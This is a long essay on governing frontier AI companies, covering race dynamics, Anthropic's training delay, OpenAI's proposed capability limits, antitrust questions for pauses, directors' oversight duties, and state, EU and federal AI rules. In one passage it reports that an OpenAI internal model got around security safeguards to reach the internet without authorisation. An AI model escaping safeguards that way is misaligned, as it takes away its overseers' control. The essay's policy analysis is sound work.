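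Directors who receive such a report should ask which danger it covers, because the argument works much better for some than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model with weak safeguards, so if four are already available, a fifth may add almost no risk. But suppose the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, and five companies each run an independent 2 percent risk. The chance that at least one loses control is 9.6 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 7.8 percent. That company was adding 1.8 points, nearly its full 2, so the other four companies' risks do little to excuse its own.

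### The dispute over dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says he wanted them to make companies finish safeguards on time and to give lawmakers tested practices they could later require of everyone. He says he never meant them to cause a large voluntary pause.

He argues that the old commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have set the company back a great deal and, in his view, benefited the public little. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed the thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The higher thresholds also implied protecting model weights against states. He thought Anthropic couldn't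 achieve this within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years.

Karnofsky also does not expect a pause by one company to alarm the world into action. A company may be unable for a long time either to show that its models are safe or to persuade outsiders that they are dangerous. Anthropic added protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

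He also denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some of those close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If B in the game got 9 instead of 5 when both companies rush, rushing now would give it an average of 10 − q, which is at least 9 however good A's detection is. Waiting would still give B 8, so the threat of a race couldn't deter a company with these payoffs.

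GovAI's researchers agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and pausing would have been a credible warning. They doubt that calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while defending the release would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting Anthropic's new reports and public goals.

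They add that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation, since it says no company can solve the problem alone. It could also have made more commitments that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Requiring board approval would take little effort and would close the gap that lets most releases go ahead without a board vote.

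Even so, GovAI's view became more favourable. Its researchers had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather the company be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

Later events partly support both sides. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its automated-R&D threshold, which supports Karnofsky's claim that a company will be franker when frankness doesn't force it to stop. But as the critics had feared, the declaration didn't trigger a pause. Anthropic then chose to delay a training run by six weeks, so a frontier developer can exercise some unilateral restraint, though the delay was far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind.

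### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, proposes a more radical way to avoid a race. It says OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

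Such a pledge makes losing less bad for a company. In the game, a company that can join the winner has less to fear from the outcome worth 3. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the pledge lowers enmity, which lets the leader take more precautions.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. The charter names nobody else to judge whether a competitor is careful enough and close enough to success, so OpenAI would have to decide this itself, after raising tens of billions of dollars from investors who expect it to win. The OpenAI Foundation's board would be a natural choice, since it serves only the mission, but nearly all its members also sit on the company's board.

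Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, then announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

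This clause limits how far OpenAI can follow a careless company, but competitors can also infer from it that one weak release could lower standards elsewhere. The Safety and Security Committee can act as a check because it can halt a release that the framework allows. For example, it could insist on seeing evidence about the rival's model before executives relax any standards.

### Limits on what the winners earn

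Another way to discourage rushing is to limit how much investors can earn. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

If a cap reduced the result of rushing alone from 10 to 7, neither company would want to rush while the other waited. But if each expected the other to rush, both would still rush, because each would get 5 by rushing and only 3 by waiting. A cap would therefore make cooperation possible but not guarantee it. OpenAI's cap was also so high that it affected only an enormous success, not everyday competition for customers.

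Competition helped end OpenAI's cap on investors' profits. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate the field, but not in a world with many good AI companies. OpenAI also needed more money to keep up. According to press reports, investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

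Boards can also change how they pay executives. Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann argued in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010) that bank executives paid in shares gain from risky bets while creditors and taxpayers bear much of the loss. They proposed linking pay to the value of a bank's debt as well as its shares, so that executives would share creditors' losses. This wouldn't work as well at AI companies, because most victims of a catastrophe would hold none of the company's shares or debt.

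After serious security failures, Microsoft told Congress in 2024 that one third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. An AI company's board could similarly tie bonuses to finishing safeguards on time or finding problems in testing. It should avoid rewarding low incident counts, because that would encourage managers to hide incidents.

However, bonuses are unlikely to sway founders. Each of Anthropic's co-founders holds ordinary shares worth roughly $20 billion at the price of the November listing. A 1 percent rise in the share price adds about $200 million to each holding, before any gifts to charity. A ban on selling shares for several years after a major release would probably influence them more than a bonus, because they couldn't sell before problems emerged.

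### Anthropic slows down and OpenAI proposes limits

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development needed limits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that each had acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Anthropic announced steps it was taking alone, while OpenAI proposed standards for the whole industry.

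| Measure | What it restricts | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of each newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones | After two weeks, though Amodei says the period may grow |
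| OpenAI's proposed limits | How far AI may exceed human ability | When developers show adequate safeguards for the next limit |

Anthropic also reassigned staff. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), dozens of technical employees had already left the company's core capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior leaders of capabilities work. A transfer on that scale is harder to reverse than a short delay.

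Amodei hopes such steps will start what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into two races, one to better practices and one to superintelligence. He doesn't think the first race justifies the second, because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. Amodei gives this objection some support by accepting that a company can influence others without being first, though less powerfully.

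OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without authorisation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues more broadly that people must choose how capable superintelligence may become relative to them. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and asked every frontier company to say the same.

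Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities both grew (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's essay, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that moves can still restrain a company for a time, but only if someone other than the people who want to cross it decides when it moves.

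Neither company has publicly given that job to its directors. Amodei explained the training delay by saying "we recently decided" and didn't say whether the board or the Trust had voted. OpenAI's two principles call for evolving limits and proof of adequate safeguards, but they don't assign either task to the Foundation or the Safety and Security Committee. The executives who announced these measures can presumably end them.

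Anthropic's board could change this by resolving that pretraining may not start until directors have seen evidence of the promised improvements. Public investors could not easily punish the board for the delay, because the founders control the general vote. For the same reason, investors could not object if the founders ended the delay early.

### How much the delay slows

A six-week delay in pretraining may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because researchers can keep looking for better methods in the meantime, and what they learn can make the eventual training run more productive.

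But the delay's main purpose isn't to slow progress. If six weeks of security work stopped a theft, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived only a day later.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post about the delay disagreed over whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would spend the time on later training, as it might have done anyway. Another answered that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily settle this, but evaluators inside the company could check how it used its computing power before and during the delay.

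Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If its leaders think AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when they build it quickly and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. But his argument assumes that stopping would have little effect on other companies. If an industry-wide slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, stopping would be the better choice as long as it had more than about a 57 percent chance of persuading the rest of the industry to slow down. The argument also depends on Anthropic's confidence that it would do better than its rivals, who may think the same about themselves.

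### A yardstick for shared limits

A limit on capabilities needs a measure, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 7 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7.

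Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. He published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing it helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, and such knowledge makes the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe more dangerous. Pachocki judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this concern. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

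Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and he thinks a complete system for pacing AI would have to offset them.

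Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the skills a model gains in that later stage of training, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they find security flaws.

A company could also keep its pretrained model just below the limit and make up the difference with better tools and later training. The limit would then change how companies made their models more capable, but it might not slow their progress.

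These weaknesses count against using loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. A board could treat loss as an early warning and require a fuller review whenever the company plans a training run expected to cross a set value. Directors would still need tests of the finished model, since a harmless model and a dangerous one could have the same loss.

Other measures reveal more about a company's conduct. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators would monitor these figures. If the same evaluators worked at several companies, they could confirm that each was keeping its promises without disclosing how capable its models were. That would raise q in the game while giving rivals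 little of the knowledge that intensifies the race.

### Whether companies may agree to pause together

American courts could treat a joint pause as an illegal conspiracy under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to hold back their products restrict supply, as a cartel does. Anthropic's delay avoids this problem because any company may slow down by itself. Several companies may slow down at once if each decides alone, but a court can infer an agreement from private talks followed by matching conduct.

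Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. There is reason to be suspicious of such arguments, because companies that cooperate over a public danger can also prolong it. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government suit that accused them of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls.

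Courts would probably treat a short, narrow pause tied to the results of safety tests more leniently than a general agreement to release fewer models. They often weigh the benefits of a joint arrangement against its harm to competition. No court appears to have decided a case about an AI pause, so a company that joined a pause would be taking a legal risk.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett considered how to organise such pauses in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would stop some of its work and others would stop related work until adequate safeguards were in place. They describe four versions of this scheme. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another in advance. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any model failed, or the law could require them to pause.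 Agreements between developers carry the clearest antitrust risk, and a legal requirement carries the least.

Companies have several ways to reduce that risk:

- They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop states or private parties from suing.
- They can work through an independent standards body. A federal law limits the damages such a body may owe if it notifies the government of its work, but this doesn't protect the companies that take part.
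- They can ask the president to sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.
- They can jointly lobby Congress for rules that bind everyone, since the law protects competitors who petition the government together.

A law with an exemption for safety agreements would provide more certainty than any of these. A law limiting how fast capabilities grow, which some members of Congress propose, would remove the need for an agreement.

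Recent proposals, as worded, allow companies to act separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits that companies could adopt "individually", though the limits would be the same for all of them. Directors can strengthen the case that their company acted independently by deciding on a pause for its own reasons, and recording those reasons, before any executive discusses the pause with a competitor.

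## What the law can require of directors and companies

A board can drop a pause it adopted voluntarily, but the law can make some of that caution compulsory. Company law sets out what directors owe the company and its stockholders, and judges usually apply it after something has gone wrong. Newer AI laws put duties on the companies themselves before anyone gets hurt, and a few of those duties bring safety information to the board.

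### What courts expect of directors

Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A stockholder can rebut it by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise, the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise. Directors who read a risk assessment, questioned the people who wrote it and approved a release would almost certainly be protected from liability, even if the model later caused thousands of deaths.

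Directors seldom have to pay damages for carelessness alone. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting at which they saw almost nothing in writing. The state legislature responded a year later by letting companies add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies added one. The clause doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, so stockholders seeking damages have to prove more than carelessness.

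One form of bad faith is failing to oversee the company at all. In the *Caremark* case (1996), about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors, a Delaware judge concluded that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company obeys the law. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in 2006. A plaintiff must show either that directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting and controls, or that they had one and consciously ignored it, so directors are not liable merely because their system works badly.

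Nearly every claim that directors had failed to oversee their company was dismissed early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company made little else, so the Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical". Managers had seen repeated signs of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers pass on warnings. Blue Bell pointed to its safety manuals and government inspections, but the court held that these did not show any effort by the directors and let the case proceed. The parties settled for $60 million.

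Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach it. According to the court, directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the suit. The money went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families, because stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf.

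Delaware judges have been reluctant to punish directors for overlooking ordinary business risks. In 2009 one dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages. Catastrophic risk is surely as central to a frontier AI company as listeria is to an ice cream maker, but food and aircraft were heavily regulated, while hardly any statute dealt with catastrophic risk from AI before 2026. An AI company's directors could therefore have argued that it was an ordinary business risk. California's frontier AI law has since weakened that argument.

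The claim belongs to the company, so before stockholders can question anyone under oath, they must also give specific reasons why at least half the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to pursue it. Most look for those reasons in corporate records. In 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect records, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. These may be enough for a claim like *Marchand*, because the plaintiff wants to show that the board never discussed safety.

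CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (2026) argues that directors need to apply their established duties under the new conditions AI creates, but that no new duties are needed. It quotes Nora Denzel, the lead independent director at the chipmaker AMD, who uses "vibe governance" to describe companies that have a policy, a framework and a training course but can't say "what evidence shows they work". A court hearing an oversight claim would seldom consider whether these measures work, because having a policy and a committee is usually enough to defeat the claim.

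### Who can enforce a public benefit

Stockholders of a PBC can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public's interests. Delaware limits these suits to stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Judging by the founders' holdings, 2 percent of the company was worth something like $28 billion at the offering price. About 24,100 shares are now enough, and many pension funds own more than that. OpenAI is unlisted, so plaintiffs there would together need about $17 billion of stock at the company's $852 billion valuation.

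This right to sue adds little for the bodies that exist to protect the mission. Anthropic's Trust probably couldn't sue, because it owns a single share with no claim on profits. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough stock to sue. But both bodies can dismiss directors, which is quicker than suing them.

Members of the public can't sue under Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute, and directors owe them no duty. Allowing them to sue would be impractical. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so if everyone it affects could enforce that purpose, any of eight billion people could take the board to court, including competitors and people who want faster releases. A legislature could avoid this by giving the right to sue to a public official instead. Attorneys general already have that right for charities, which is how two of them came to negotiate with OpenAI, but the PBC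 statute gives them no such role.

Even a successful suit might achieve little. Unless a company's charter provides otherwise, directors who fail to strike the balance are not considered disloyal or in bad faith, so the usual clause protects them from damages. A judge could order them to reconsider, but no Delaware court appears to have done so on the ground that a board gave the public too little weight.

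Evidence would also be scarce, because Delaware requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, as saying that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much.

### A board that never asked

Suppose a listed public benefit corporation develops frontier models. Its seven directors met 12 times in two years and discussed revenue, hiring and computing contracts. They never asked whether a new model could help someone cause mass death, and nobody told them that tests in March suggested it might. The company released the model in May. In September a user followed the model's instructions to make a toxin that killed 300 people, and the company paid the families $4 billion.

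A retired teacher who has owned 50 shares since before the release could bring the oversight claim. She asks for the minutes, finds no mention of catastrophic risk, and argues, as the plaintiff did in *Marchand*, that the directors made no effort to learn about the most important danger in their business. A court would probably let the case proceed. She owns too little stock to sue over the public benefit, but a pension fund with $30 million of shares could. The directors never made an informed decision, so they couldn't easily rely on the statute's protection for such decisions.

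Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

| Change to the facts | Oversight claim | Public benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| A safety committee met every quarter and heard only reassuring reports | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| The committee heard about the March tests and ignored them | Strong, if the plaintiff can show that the directors knew and chose not to act | Also strong, since ignoring a warning is not weighing it |
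| The committee heard about the tests, debated them and approved the release | Probably fails | Probably fails, unless no sensible person would have approved |
| The board never asked, but nobody was hurt | Little or no loss for the company to recover | A judge could in principle order the board to weigh the risk |

Directors can therefore protect themselves with little effort by setting up a committee, putting safety on its agenda and keeping minutes. This is much better than never asking about safety, and it gives a worried employee somewhere to send a warning. But the board gets this protection for having a process, whether or not the process finds anything.

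Directors may also fear learning too much. Larcker, an emeritus accounting professor at Stanford, points out that a director who uses AI to research the company may find something that calls for further inquiry, and could face legal trouble for not pursuing it. But avoiding such research would be a poor defence at a frontier company, because under *Marchand* directors can be liable if they make no attempt to inform themselves.

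### Rules written for frontier AI

Three American states and the European Union (EU) have adopted rules that apply before a disaster.

| Rule | When it applies | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act | From January 1, 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
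| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2, 2025, and fines since August 2, 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |

California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

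By law, a large developer in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover testing, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance and the risks of internal deployment. The company decides what to promise in each area, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require directors to approve the framework.

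Companies must also report serious incidents. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code gives companies two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Executives who have to report an incident to officials will find it hard to hide it from their own board. A deadline that starts at discovery is less useful when employees see something odd but don't understand it, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

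California requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. These summaries cover models that are used inside the company but have not gone through a release decision. A board could ask for the same summaries with almost no extra work for the company.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The White House has moved faster. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For directors, it matters a lot whether those auditors report to the board or to the executives who hired them.

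California's whistleblower rules affect directors most directly. A large developer must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. It must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report. Companies may not punish these employees for raising concerns with the authorities. The protection covers only these employees, so an engineer in sales who noticed a missing filter might not qualify and would then have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

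### What the European code asks of a board

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice gives the most detail on who should do what. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

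The code divides responsibility among four groups. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk. Executives take responsibility for particular risks. At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and may not run the business activities that create the risk. Internal auditors or outsiders report to the board, or to the independent body, on whether the whole system is adequate. The board must also check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

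These assignments closely follow the "three lines" that banks use. They would fill several gaps that SaferAI found in companies' frameworks, including the lack of board risk committees. But the code lets companies adapt the assignments to their own structure, and it doesn't require a board vote before a release.

### A fine worth eight minutes of sales

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. In the earlier example of a company that gains $5 billion by releasing a model early, a $1 million fine would equal 0.02 percent of the gain.

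Europe's maximum fine is much higher, at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have annual revenue of $68 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost even more.

Stockholder lawsuits give American companies another reason to obey the state laws. The business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly let their company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. If a board did nothing after learning that executives were skipping tests required by the published framework, stockholders could bring an oversight claim much like the one against Boeing. The settlement could be hundreds of times larger than the fine.

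Investors can also sue listed companies over false statements. If buyers of the 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering proved that a false safety claim in the prospectus had inflated the price by $5 a share, damages could reach about $5.6 billion. The threat of such lawsuits makes executives careful about what they publish, which may make their statements more accurate or vaguer.

State attorneys general can also use older laws, as California's attorney general did in suing OpenAI. A published framework would help in such a case because it shows what the company thought was necessary.

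### A safety committee by law and signatures from executives

*Marchand* only makes it risky for a board to have no oversight system. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose going further by amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that each had invented its own structure to address safety concerns and that these structures created new conflicts of interest. A legal requirement would set the same minimum for every company, including those whose founders have no interest in governance experiments.

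Audit committees offer a precedent for safety committees. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies' audit committees to consist of independent directors, choose the outside auditor, take complaints about accounting and be able to hire advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee might add little unless it had similar powers, which would let it commission its own tests.

Corporate law comes from the state where a company is incorporated, so a company can avoid one state's requirements by reincorporating in another. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. A federal law or a stock exchange's listing rule would be harder to avoid, although a listing rule wouldn't apply to private companies such as OpenAI.

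Lawmakers could also require executives to certify what they tell the board. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. A similar law for AI companies might require the chief executive to certify that the company ran every test its framework requires on the version it is releasing, and that the board has seen all the serious objections. In the earlier audit example, a chief executive who had to sign such a statement would probably have asked someone to check which version the testers had used.

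Certification works best for facts like these, because an executive can honestly sign a statement that the risk is very low and still be wrong. Convictions are also hard to win. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the 2002 certification rules.

### Making companies pay for the risk

Stricter liability would lead companies to give more weight to the harm their decisions could cause outsiders. Under negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when nobody fully understands why a model acted as it did. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

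Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed partly solving this by charging extra damages when the same kind of conduct causes a smaller accident. Suppose careless training leads to one catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents that do $10 million of harm each, and the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion more than the company could pay. Adding $2 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the company bear the full expected cost. But that is 200 times the harm in each case, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the actual harm. The method also fails if the catastrophe happens before any of the smaller accidents.

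Compulsory insurance could make companies pay for the risk of an accident before one happens. Each American nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a shared fund that brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each company a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. Insurance would also give directors a risk estimate from an insurer with its own money at stake. If an insurer charged $50 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss, it presumably put the yearly chance of that loss below 5 percent.

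Insurers need many past claims to set reliable prices, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so they might refuse to cover the largest risks or guess at the premium. Insurance can also reduce the pressure on decision-makers, as it did at Boeing, where insurers paid the directors' settlement.

### Three bills before Congress

No federal law yet lets the government block a dangerous model. In September 2026, dozens of groups wrote to Senate leaders asking them to adopt binding standards set by government, require independent audits, and not weaken stronger state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026). Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

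| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

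The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would seem to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

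The politics have shifted quickly. In June, an earlier version of Trahan's bill, written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the December bills would override stronger state laws, and only one of them, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer. Its sponsors published their outline on November 19 in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

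But these are still proposals, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and at the recent pace a company could release about five major models in that time. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

Boards would still need to oversee safety after government approval. American regulators had certified the 737 MAX, relying partly on Boeing's own employees to check the design, but the court still expected Boeing's directors to oversee safety themselves. An AI company's board would repeat their mistake if it relied on a government evaluator's approval instead of overseeing safety itself.

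### Whether private governance can stand in for law

Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita made the best-known case for public rules in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written in the weeks after OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman. Board Agenda quotes his conclusion that even the most creative corporate structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He argued that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down.

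Tallarita gave several reasons for expecting private structures to fail before then. Profit gradually wears down a company's social purpose, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", and nobody had yet designed a company that was immune to it. Making directors independent of investors removes a reason to neglect safety but doesn't give them a reason to pursue it. Directors also need some mental distance from the people who build AI. He thought OpenAI's old board might have had too little because so many of its members were AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them might also have too little.

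His earlier study with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel supports the point about incentives. They examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider employees, customers and communities. The directors negotiated gains for stockholders, and often for executives and themselves, but almost nothing for anyone else. Like those laws, PBC status mainly permits directors to consider other interests. Unlike the companies in that study, Anthropic and OpenAI have added people whose job is to look after the mission.

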